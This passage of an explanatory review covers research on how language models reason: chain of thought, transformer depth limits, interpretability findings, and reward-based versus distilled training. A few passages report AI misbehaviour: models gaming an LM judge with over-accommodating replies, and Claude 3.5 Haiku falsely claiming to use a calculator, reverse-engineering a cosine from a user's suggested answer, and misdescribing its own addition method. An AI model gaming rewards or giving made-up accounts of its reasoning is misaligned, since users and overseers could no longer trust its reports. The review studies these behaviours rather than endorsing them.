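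Their prompts contained the whole graph, but the facts a language model needs are often scattered through its training data. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) describes a setup closer to this, where the connections appear only as separate training examples. Success also depended on the kind of graph in that setup.

### Putting the thoughts back

One possible remedy for the missing thoughts is to collect them. Phan and colleagues, mostly at Meta, did this to build a model that imitates chatbot users. They started with Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers. They first switched off this reasoning mode and trained the model to predict users' messages in 21.2 million examples from human conversations.

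One of their tests was MISTAKES, which *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) also uses. The model gets a school maths problem and a description of a misconception, and has to choose the wrong answer that a student with this misconception would give. The table shows accuracy and the median number of words the model wrote before answering.

| Stage of training | Accuracy | Words before the answer |
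| --- | --- | --- |
| Original Qwen3.5-9B | 60.7% | 540 |
| After training on users' messages | 25.7% | 56 |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 36.0% | 1 |
| Finished model, with thoughts included | 63.0% | 583 |

Phan and colleagues added a stage to the finished model's training, between the training on messages and the reinforcement learning. This stage used 2,155 conversations in which people had reported why they sent their messages and what they thought of the replies. The model learned to write a thought of this kind before each message.

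Users' messages appear in the logs without any reasoning in front of them, and the model had learned to write that way. The habit was hard to undo, since switching the reasoning mode back on for the third model changed neither its accuracy nor the single word it wrote before answering. The fall to 25.7% therefore does not mean that the model had lost its knowledge of how students go wrong.

The score recovered to 63.0%, only 2.3 points above the original, so the reported thoughts probably did more to restore an ability than to teach one. A couple of thousand conversations with chatbots are unlikely to have taught the model much about mistakes in maths. Phan and colleagues did not report a version with irrelevant thoughts, which would show whether the content mattered or only the practice of writing something first. Reasoning also helped much less across a broad set of simulation tasks, where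 models that reasoned during reinforcement learning finished 1.5 to 1.8 points ahead of those that did not.

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a model with three billion parameters to predict the next line of everyday conversations, with no record of what the speakers were thinking. They measured the average log-probability the model gave to the real line, where a number closer to zero is better. Ordinary training on the real lines improved this from −3.56 to −1.72. It reached −1.24 when the model wrote a thought first and training rewarded thoughts that made the real line more likely.

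Thinking had the opposite effect when the reward came from another language model, which judged how well each reply matched the meaning and information of the real one. The judge's scores rose during training, most of all for the model that thought first, but the log-probability of the real replies fell to −4.4 without thinking and to −10.2 with it. The models had learned to write long, over-accommodating replies that the judge scored highly.

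Gandhi and colleagues also asked two people to choose between generated and real lines without knowing which was which. The raters preferred the generated line 36.5% of the time for the original model, 47.25% after ordinary training and 49.75% after training with thoughts. They never preferred a line from the models trained with the judge. With only 100 examples, the gap between 47.25% and 49.75% could easily be due to chance, so the main evidence for thinking first is the log-probabilities.

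Both studies found that a model can predict people better if it thinks first, provided that its training rewards thinking about what people would really say. In one of Gandhi and colleagues' examples, a child tells their mother about a rash. The model with ordinary training replied that the child should perhaps go to the doctor. The model that thought before replying offered to call the doctor and stay at home with the child, which is closer to how a mother would respond. Training had rewarded this second model for any thought that raised the probability it gave to the real reply, whether or not the thought resembled anything the speaker had been thinking.

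## Does the reasoning happen inside the network or in the text it writes?

A model that writes out steps before it answers can reason within a single forward pass or through the text it writes. These two ways of reasoning have different limits, and the steps the model writes may differ from the ones its layers compute.

### What a fixed number of layers rules out

In one game, a ball is hidden under one of five cups in a row. A text lists a long series of swaps, such as "second and fifth", and ends with the question of where the ball is. Most people would follow the ball through the swaps in order. A network that answers immediately can't use a separate layer for each swap if there are more swaps than layers.

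It could instead combine the swaps into pairs, then the pairs into fours, much as Kim, He and colleagues' search network joined the links of a graph. Ten layers would then cover 1,024 swaps, but a longer list needs more layers, and the number of layers is fixed once a network is trained.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) starts from earlier proofs that a transformer which answers immediately can solve only problems in a small class called TC⁰. Circuits of reasonable size with a fixed number of layers can solve these problems however long the input is. The cup game is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that changes state with each symbol it reads. Tracking five cups is among the hardest problems such a machine can solve, and it lies outside TC⁰ if a widely held conjecture is true. Finding out whether a directed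 graph has a path from one node to another also lies outside TC⁰ if a similar conjecture is true.

Widening the network without adding layers would hardly help. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), the width would probably have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the input to solve the path problem. Letting the number of layers grow with the logarithm of the length would be enough.

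These results concern inputs of unlimited length. A network with 80 layers might well track a few hundred swaps without writing anything, if it had learned the method in training.

### What written steps add

Now suppose the network can write the ball's position after each swap. Each forward pass then only has to combine the last position with the next swap, and the token it writes feeds the result into the first layer of the next pass. A longer list of swaps needs more tokens but no more layers.

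Merrill and Sabharwal proved how much this can add. Let n be the length of the input and t(n) the number of tokens the network may write before it answers. Then

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n))

TIME(t(n)) contains every problem that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) steps. CoT(t(n)) contains every problem that some transformer can solve by writing t(n) tokens. A transformer can simulate a Turing machine by writing one token per step. In the proof, the tokens record the machine's state and what it writes on its tape, and attention heads look up the entries that the next step needs.

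| Tokens written before the answer | What transformers can solve |
| --- | --- |
| None | At most the problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more at best |
| About n | Every finite automaton, including the cup game, and some harder problems |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time |

Merrill and Sabharwal could not name a concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of tokens would help. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) proves that even a small increase in the number of steps lets transformers solve problems they could not solve with fewer.

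The mathematicians chose the weights in these proofs and idealised the attention heads, so the proofs show what some transformer could do, not what training will produce. They still help with the disagreement under Byrnes's post. The commenter was right that sampling removes the limit on consecutive steps if the state of the calculation fits into text, as the ball's position does. But Byrnes's reply still applies when a single step is too hard for one pass. In that case, writing helps only if the model can break the step into smaller ones.

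The feedback can also be internal activations instead of words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses looped transformers, which send their activations through the same layers again. With as many loops as a chain of thought has steps, such a network can carry out any deterministic computation that the chain of thought can.

### Short chains inside one pass

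Some reasoning could still happen within a single pass. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for it in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They built an approximate copy of the network out of 30 million features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced which features influenced which. They then checked their findings by changing the same features in the original model.

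The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to raise the probability of Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so both inference through Texas and a memorised shortcut contributed to the original answer.

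The model could also use a number without writing it. When asked to complete (4 + 5) × 3, it activated features for 4 + 5 that by default lead it to write 9. Other features represented the multiplication that followed, and the model wrote 27, using 9 as an intermediate result.

Another example comes from ordinary text, a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The citation continues with the year of publication, 1995. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, and the features active when the network predicted it included one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year became 1998. The network had learned to do this sum even though people don't write it out in citations, as it would have to for the sentence about 391 tiles.

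Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose to publish successes. The model had also been trained as an assistant, so some of these computations may partly come from post-training. Their results establish that chains of two or three dependent steps can happen within a single forward pass, but not how common such chains are.

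Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured how often models manage such chains. One question was which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. He died at 86, so the answer is radon, and the model has to give it immediately. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the questions that joined two facts and 34% of those that joined three. Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%. These models are no longer the newest, but we would expect a limit on depth to produce this drop from two facts to three. The network can't look up the element until it has found the age, and if it finds the age in a late layer, few layers remain for the second lookup.

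### Plans and beliefs that the text doesn't show

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for a rhyming couplet. Its first line ended in "grab it" and its second in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected features at the line break for a new final word, and the model ended the next line with that word 70% of the time.

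Bachmann and Nagarajan's models never learned to look ahead like this on the star graphs. Rhyme is probably easier to learn, because even a vague idea of the rhyming word helps to predict the words before it, so partial progress lowers the loss. The model may also sometimes rhyme without planning, since the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

Later passes can use the plan for "rabbit" even though it isn't in the text, because attention heads read the activations at earlier positions as well as the tokens there. The limit on depth still applies, so if layer 20 produces a result at the line break, only the layers after 20 can use it at later positions. A plan can last for the whole line, but the network can't keep developing it from one word to the next unless it writes something down.

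In a small artificial case, we can calculate exactly what a network ought to keep track of. Suppose a source repeats a cycle of three digits: a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point has to work out which stage the source has reached. Write their belief as a row of probabilities η, one for each stage, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a table of the chances of moving from one stage to another while producing the digit x. After seeing x, the belief becomes

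η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Before any digits, each stage has probability 1/3, and the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. After "10", the source is about to produce either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, with equal probability, so the next digit is again a coin toss. But if a 0 now appears, the reader can be certain that a 1 will follow. If a 0 had been the very first digit, the chance of a 1 after it would have been only 2/3. The two beliefs give the same prediction for the next digit and different predictions for the one after.

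*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers trained on such sources keep track of these beliefs. For one source with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal pattern when plotted in a triangle. A linear map from the network's 64 internal activations recovered the pattern. A map fitted to only 20% of the data also worked on new inputs, and the pattern disappeared when the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which input.

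They used another source to separate beliefs from predictions. An observer of this source can have 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token. Distances between the network's internal states matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match. For distances between next-token predictions, R² was 0.31. The network had kept distinctions that don't affect the next token's probabilities but do affect those of later tokens.

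This is the same kind of calculation as estimating from five good moves whether a chess player is an expert, and the network does it without writing anything. It is a limited kind of inference, because the same rule applies at every token and the network never has to choose what to work out next. The networks were also small, and the sources had only a few hidden states.

### Written reasoning that fails outside its training

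A chain of thought could extend these short internal chains if each written step really is a step in a method. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) doubted that the steps are, and tested this on models they trained from scratch so that they knew exactly what the training data contained. The models ranged from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, and most were small.

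The tasks used short strings of letters and two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, going back to A after Z. The other moves the first letter to the end. The models had to apply two operations in a row and write out the resulting string after each one. Given ABCD and the instruction to replace and then move, the correct output is NOPQ, then OPQN.

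The models got everything right in 100% of cases on combinations of operations they had trained on, but in only 0.01% on a new combination of familiar operations. In one test, the models had trained on every pair of operations except replacing the letters twice. Their first step was always right, but almost all their final answers were wrong. Zhao and colleagues think the models followed the most similar pair from training. For example, replacing the letters of ABCD twice should give ABCD back, but a model that writes NOPQ and then moves the first letter to the end gets OPQN.

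In another test, models trained only on replacing and then moving had to move first and then replace. They got every final answer right, although every intermediate step was wrong. The order doesn't affect the result, so the models could follow their old routine and still reach OPQN.

Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five, and tended to add or drop letters until the string had four. Fine-tuning on 0.015% of the missing cases quickly taught the models the new combinations.

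Some of these failures are less surprising than others. In the examples of conditions where the score fell to exactly zero, the model was trained on only one operation and then given the name of the other. Its training contained nothing about what that name meant, so a person would fail too. A model trained on only one order of operations can also fit its training data without using the instruction. The failure on the missing pair is stronger evidence, because the models had seen both operations in both positions and still hadn't learned to apply them independently.

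Zhao and colleagues also give a theorem to explain the failures:

R_test ≤ R̂_train + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

R_test is the expected loss on new problems, R̂_train is the average loss on n training examples, and B is the largest possible loss. Δ measures how far the new problems differ from the training problems, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. The inequality holds with probability 1 − δ, but it only sets an upper limit on the expected loss. Once Δ reaches 1/2, that limit is at least B, which no loss can exceed anyway. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a model to fail on problems unlike any in its training, and it is consistent with the model doing perfectly on them.

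The experiments show that a model can write fluent, correct-looking steps without having learned the general method, and that training on a narrow set of examples may not teach it. These findings may not apply to frontier models, because they learn from text that contains the same operations in many combinations and lengths. In Kim, He and colleagues' search experiment, whether a network learned to search at all depended on how varied its training graphs were.

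Zhao and colleagues found similar patterns in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B, but they first fine-tuned these models on the artificial tasks, so they measured the effect of narrow training on a larger model. They acknowledge that nobody outside the companies knows how far a test question is from a commercial model's training data. A fairer test would be to define an unfamiliar operation in the prompt and have the model combine it with familiar ones.

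### Long division

In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) take the opposite view of written steps. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information using one's own intellectual capacity, and argue that it can be purely behavioural. On this view, a model that imitates a person thinking aloud, tests its steps and revises them is reasoning, even if it doesn't understand the concepts. They point out that children learn to reason partly by imitation, and that adults often use methods they couldn't justify.

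Long division is a good test, since most people learn it as a recipe. To divide 9,842 by 7, we go through the digits from the left and keep a remainder r, which starts at 0. For each digit d, we write down how many times 7 goes into 10r + d and carry the new remainder forward. 7 goes into 9 once, with remainder 2. It then goes into 28 four times with remainder 0, into 4 zero times with remainder 4, and into 42 six times, so the answer is 1,406.

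A model could write these lines because they appeared in its training data, which we can rule out by changing the number. It could also have the quotient before it writes the lines, and write ones that look right around it. We can test for this by changing the first remainder in the text from 2 to 3 and letting the model continue. If it is using the written remainder, the next digits of the quotient should be 5, 4 and 8, and it should end with 1,548, remainder 6. If it still ends with 1,406 without openly correcting the mistake, the quotient came from somewhere else.

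A model that passes such tests for numbers of many lengths is dividing, whatever it was trained to imitate. Kempt and Lavie are right that simulating long division produces an actual quotient, unlike simulating a storm, which makes nothing wet, because a quotient can be written as text.

It is less clear that dividing is reasoning. A pocket calculator also gets 1,406, and few people would say that it reasons. Kempt and Lavie's definition excludes the calculator only if it has no intellectual capacity of its own, and whether the model has such a capacity is what's in dispute. Their remarks on testing and revising are more helpful. The recipe for division doesn't include deciding that a word problem calls for division, or noticing that 1,548 can't be the answer for 9,842 because 7 × 1,548 is more than 10,000. If choosing and checking steps is what distinguishes reasoning from calculation, whether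 a model reasons depends on how widely it can do those things.

By that standard, the models that added or dropped letters to reach a familiar length weren't reasoning, though every line they wrote looked like a reasoning step. Kempt and Lavie concede that simulated reasoning is brittle and lacks common sense, and that one wrong step can spoil everything after it. They regard it as flawed reasoning, while Zhao and colleagues call it a mirage. Part of the disagreement is about how wide a range of problems a method must cover to count as reasoning.

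Kempt and Lavie restrict their claim to models further trained to reason, and accept that earlier models may have been "stochastic parrots", a phrase for systems that recombine words without understanding them. Their argument doesn't support a sharp boundary between the two. If behaviour is what counts, a base model that correctly continues a division it has never seen is doing the same thing as a model trained with rewards for correct answers.

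They also consider whether a model works through the same kind of steps internally and then writes them down, but they find this implausible for current models. Lindsey and colleagues' results on addition support this view. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimated the rough size of the sum and worked out its last digit in parallel, but when asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school. Parallel pathways suit a network's layers better than the school method of carrying digits from right to left, which is suited to working in writing.

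### Several voices in one trace

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that models trained to reason do better partly because they simulate a discussion in their written reasoning. The researchers collected answers to 8,262 problems from two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and from ordinary assistants. They then used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to look for signs of conversation in the text.

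Controlling for text length, DeepSeek-R1's text contained questions followed by its own answers about 35 percentage points more often than that of its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. It contained changes of perspective 21 points more often. Such exchanges were more common on harder problems. When DeepSeek-R1 rewrote a sentence about flinging hatred into a fire, the judge distinguished seven perspectives, including one for proposing new wordings and one for objecting when they changed the meaning.

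The number of voices counted depends on the judge. Kim and colleagues tested the judge on transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed, and its estimates of the number of speakers correlated with the actual number at 0.86. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test doesn't show that the judge can recognise one person arguing with themselves.

An experiment on a smaller model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, gives firmer evidence that conversational habits matter. The researchers found an internal feature that is active on expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" in conversations. They strengthened or weakened it while the model played Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy on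 1,024 problems from 27.1% to 54.8%, and weakening it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Strengthening a random conversational feature improved accuracy by about four percentage points more than strengthening a random non-conversational one.

Strengthening the surprise feature also made the model check its work nearly six more times per problem, which suggests a simpler explanation than a society of agents. People often say "Oh!" just before they change course, and dropping a bad attempt early helps in Countdown. A single simulated agent who doubts their own work could therefore gain as much as a group. On the simulator view, there may be no fact about how many agents a trace contains, just as there was no fact about which object was the answer when the model played twenty questions.

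### Do the written steps cause the answer?

If a problem needs more consecutive steps than the network can perform in one pass, a model that reliably solves it by writing must be using something it wrote. On an easier problem, the network may reach the answer without the text. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Lanham and colleagues in which final answers often stayed the same after the researchers corrupted or removed the written steps. The models probably didn't need all of those steps.

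Extra tokens sometimes help a model even when they are meaningless. Kempt and Lavie describe work by Pfau and colleagues, who replaced the written steps with filler tokens. The model did as well as it did with real steps, on a task it couldn't do when it answered immediately. Filler gives the network more positions at which to compute in parallel, but it can't lengthen a chain of dependent steps, because the filler tokens are the same whatever the network has just computed. In the cup game, if the list were long enough, writing a row of dots would not work in place of writing the ball's position.

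The Countdown experiment doesn't show whether the gain came through the text the model wrote. Kim and colleagues changed the network's activations at every token, including those of the final answer, so the change could have improved the answer directly. Their statistical analysis attributed less than a quarter of the effect to the kinds of checking and planning they had measured. They could test whether the text was responsible by giving the altered model's text to an unaltered one and asking only for the answer.

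Lindsey and colleagues traced the cause directly in three examples. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku found the square root of 0.64 by working out the square root of 64, as its text said. In the other two, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate. In one of these, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation, though their method might have missed one.

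In the last example, the user added that they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model divided 4 by 5 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. It had worked backward from the user's answer to a step that would produce it. When the researchers changed the user's suggestion, the model changed its cosine to fit. When they suggested answers to the square-root problem, the model sometimes wavered in its text but still found that the square root of 64 was 8.

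## What do post-training and reinforcement learning change?

A base model that continues the confused student's post with 2/5 is predicting well, and more pretraining on such posts would make that answer more likely. Developers who want an assistant that answers 5/6 need another kind of training. They can train the model to imitate good answers, or let it attempt problems and reward successful attempts. Researchers disagree about whether rewards give a model any reasoning ability it did not already have from pretraining.

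### From matching text to earning rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model receives a problem x and writes a whole attempt y, including its reasoning. A checking program compares the final answer with the known solution, or runs the code that the model wrote. It returns a reward r of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training adjusts the weights θ to raise the average reward over many problems and attempts:

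J(θ) = E[r(x, y)]

Developers need to supply only the final answer, because the model writes its own reasoning. The checker ignores the wording, so an attempt no person would have written can still get the full reward.

We can compare this with the pretraining rule on a small example. Suppose a model asked for 1/2 + 1/3 answers 2/5 with probability 0.7, 5/6 with probability 0.2 and 1/6 with probability 0.1. Treat each answer as a single choice with its own score z. The average reward is then the probability of 5/6, and differentiating the softmax gives

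∂J/∂zₖ = pₖ(1 − pₖ) for the correct answer k, and ∂J/∂zᵢ = −pₖpᵢ for every other answer

The results are 0.16 for 5/6, −0.14 for 2/5 and −0.02 for 1/6. Training adds a multiple of these numbers to the scores, so the correct answer, 5/6, becomes more likely. Pretraining on a text that contained 5/6 would raise that answer's score in proportion to 1 − pₖ, which is 0.8.

The extra factor pₖ matters most when the model is almost never right. If pₖ is 0.001, copying raises the correct answer's score with a strength of 0.999, while the reward raises it with a strength of only about 0.001. In practice, the program samples a few attempts at each problem, then makes the successful ones more likely and the others less likely. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has only about an 8% chance of a success in eight attempts, so the program usually has no successful attempt to make more likely.

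Rewards can also encourage behaviour that pretraining does not. In reinforcement learning, the model continues from its own words, rather than from the training text as in teacher forcing, and every token in a successful attempt gets some of the credit. A habit of checking sums can therefore grow because it leads to more correct answers, even if few authors wrote down their checks. A pointless sentence in a successful attempt also becomes more likely, but this effect averages out over enough attempts.

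### Does the reward add ability?

Reward-trained models usually beat their base models when each gets one attempt per problem. To find out whether they have gained an ability or only become more consistent, researchers compare the models over many attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

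A model that solves a problem in 5% of its attempts has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts.

Training can raise a model's accuracy on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. After training, it always solves six of them and never solves the other four. Its average score on one attempt has risen from 5% to 60%. But with 100 attempts per problem, the trained model still solves only six, while the base model would probably solve all ten.

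Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, mainly from the Qwen2.5 family, with versions trained on maths problems using reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learning versions did better with one attempt per problem. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every maths benchmark. On one benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

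During training, one model's single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's did not close the gap between the two models.

Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success. Answers in the AIME, an American maths competition used in the study, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have about a 64% chance of producing the right one in 1,024 tries. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In a set of school maths problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hard problems it answered correctly. For the AIME, it had one for five of six, leaving out an ambiguous case. These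 samples are small, but the pattern also appeared in programming, where passing all the tests by luck is nearly impossible. However, the starting models for programming had already had some post-training, so that comparison is weaker evidence about base models.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current reward-trained models reason within the limits of their base models. In a supporting test on only two problems, they found that a base model assigned about the same probability to its reward-trained version's solutions as to its own more typical ones.

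Their results are good evidence that this training mostly made existing solutions more frequent. Whether that counts as adding ability depends partly on how long the task is. Suppose a proof needs 100 steps. A base model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the whole proof in about one attempt in 38,000. If training raises the rate to 99% per step, the model will succeed in about 37% of attempts. It can then regularly complete a proof that it almost never completed before, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

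Pass@k needs a limit on k for the same reason. Yue and colleagues point out that even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution. They reasonably chose practical numbers of attempts, but whether an ability counts as rare or missing then depends on the limit. A base model's rare successes are also of little use to someone who can't tell which of its 256 answers is correct.

They left open whether much longer training would change the result. ProRL, a 2025 paper from researchers at Nvidia, reported that it did, with a small model learning to solve problems that its starting model had failed on every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that rewards can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. A curriculum gives a model problems in a planned order, usually from easier to harder. The factor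 pₖ suggests why this could help, since success on easier problems may raise the chance of a first success on harder ones.

Reinforcement learning can create new abilities, since networks with random starting weights have learned superhuman chess and Go through it. But researchers disagree about how much new ability language models gain from current reinforcement learning, and the amount probably depends on how long the training lasts and which problems it uses.

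### Knowing how and knowing when

Another way to find out what training added is to try to rebuild the trained model from its base model. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin et al., 2025) describes attempts to do this for nine "thinking models", which write out long reasoning before they answer. Four had been trained by reinforcement learning alone, four by copying DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and one by copying followed by reinforcement learning.

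The researchers first grouped the sentences in each thinking model's reasoning by the model's activations, which gave 5 to 15 groups per model. They interpret each group as a kind of reasoning step, such as checking a result, backtracking or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they trained a vector to add to the base model's activations so that it would continue more as the thinking model would.

They then built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text and the thinking model processes it too. When both predict the same next token, the base model continues. When their predictions differ, the thinking model's activations determine which kind of step should come next, and the program adds the vector for that kind of step to the base model's activations. For the models trained only by rewards, the program did this at roughly 5% to 12% of tokens.

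The measure of success is the share of the gap between the base model and the thinking model that the hybrid closes:

gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (thinking − base)

On average across three sets of maths problems, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for the models trained only with rewards, and 11% for those trained to copy DeepSeek-R1. The table gives accuracy on one of the sets, MATH500, for five of the nine models.

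| Thinking model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Thinking | Gap recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | Rewards | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 82.7% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Rewards | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Copying | 66.5% | 68.1% | 93.4% | 5.7% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Copying | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% |
| QwQ-32B | Copying, then rewards | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14.3% |

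To check that the vectors mattered, Venhoff and colleagues replaced them with random directions of the same size in two of the reward-trained pairs. The hybrids then did worse than the base models. Choosing the kind of step at random reduced the recovered share from about 77% to between 20% and 28%.

They conclude that base models can already carry out the steps, and that training with rewards mainly teaches a model when to use them. This fits the finding that base models can solve the same problems given enough attempts. But the thinking model supervises every token the hybrid writes, and the researchers trained the vectors to predict what the thinking model would write. The experiment therefore shows that the base model needs only occasional correction, but leaves open whether it could reason as well without the thinking model.

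Some of the recovered gap may also have little to do with reasoning. Yue and colleagues observed that base models often produce badly formatted or nonsensical answers when the prompt has no worked examples. A vector that keeps a base model working on the problem could raise its score without improving any step of its reasoning. More of the gap remained on harder problems. The hybrid for Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B recovered 93.6% of the gap on grade-school problems but only about half on competition problems that the researchers had kept out of training.

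Even if the conclusion is right, learning when to use a step is a large part of learning to reason. A student who knows how to check an answer but never thinks to do it benefits little from knowing how.

The table also shows why we can't infer what training added from a high score alone. R1-Distill-32B and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B both score over 95% on MATH500, and their base models start from nearly the same accuracy. Yet the same method rebuilds most of one model's gain and little of the other's. Frontier models are now much stronger than either, but a high score from one of them wouldn't show what training added either.

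### Copying a reasoner

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher's written reasoning, using the same loss as pretraining. Because this loss doesn't have the factor pₖ, distillation can teach a student steps that it would almost never have produced by itself. In Yue and colleagues' tests, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 outperformed its base model at every number of attempts, unlike the reward-trained models.

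The low 11% figure for copying fits this, because vectors that draw only on what the base model can already do would miss anything the teacher had added. Venhoff and colleagues accept that their method may have missed the right vectors for these models. They also found that the hybrids recovered more of the gap when the base model was larger, perhaps because larger base models can already do more of the teacher's steps.

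A model trained only to copy a teacher model has no reward to push it past that teacher. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), which describes a family of reasoning models, reports that copying a strong teacher was very effective at giving smaller models reasoning ability, but that surpassing the teacher required large-scale reinforcement learning on problems of increasing difficulty.

In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked whether student models learn a teacher model's way of reasoning or only its style. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with six student models trained to imitate it, and with the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of those students, on tasks such as arithmetic and logic. They measured how closely the length of each model's reasoning tracked the time people took on the same problems.

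The correlation was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.53 on average for the instruction-tuned models and 0.34 for the students. The students wrote long answers, but the length depended less on what people found hard. Hu and colleagues suggest that this comes from how copying assigns credit. Reinforcement learning reinforces a long chain of thought if it leads to a correct answer, whereas a copying student learns from a filler word in the same way as from the decisive step of a proof.

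This explanation is plausible, but the experiment measures how models distribute their effort rather than how well they reason. The students averaged 90.0% accuracy, compared with 85.7% for the instruction-tuned models, and every student's average was at least as high as its counterpart's. The teacher was also much larger than the students. A fairer comparison of training by rewards and training by copying would include small models trained by rewards on the same problems.

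Hu and colleagues also claim that students multiply the length of their answers by about 2.44 whatever the difficulty. This can be true only on average. They calculated their correlations from the logarithm of length, so multiplying every length by 2.44 would add the same constant to each logarithm and leave the correlation at 0.53. It fell to 0.34, so the students must have lengthened some answers by much larger factors than others.

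### The case for rewards from the start

*General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (Han, Pari and colleagues, 2025) argues that training a model to predict text first may limit what it can later learn from rewards. Its main analogy compares two Go programs. AlphaGo began by copying human games and then improved through rewards. AlphaZero started from random weights, learned only by playing against itself, and became the stronger player.

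AlphaZero differed from AlphaGo in other ways as well, so Han and colleagues ran their own comparison on a small 9×9 board. One network learned only from rewards. Another first copied games by the top 100 players and then trained on the following objective:

average reward − β · KL(new network ‖ copying network)

The KL term measures how far the new network's probabilities have moved from those it learned by copying. Developers often add such a penalty when training language models, because without it the model may learn to produce nonsense that earns high rewards. A larger β keeps the network closer to the players it copied.

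The network trained only by rewards won every game against the one trained only by copying. Against the network trained both ways, it won 66% of games when the penalty's weight, β, was 0.1 and 92% when β was 0.5. The penalty seems to explain much of the combined network's weakness. Han and colleagues say that without the penalty, and with unlimited training, rewards alone and the combination could lead to the same play.

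The researchers also trained a language model, Qwen 1.5B, to recognise which vector in a multiple-choice list was at right angles to a given one. Before this training, the model got 89% of the test questions right. Training with rewards alone raised this to 93%. When the researchers first trained the model on questions and answers without any working, and then used rewards, it got every training question right but only 80% of the test questions. It had learned to answer immediately, so it no longer wrote out steps that the rewards could strengthen.

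That result suggests that training on answers without the steps behind them is risky, and it resembles the habit that Phan and colleagues' model picked up from chat logs. It doesn't show whether pretraining is harmful, because both versions started from the same pretrained model.

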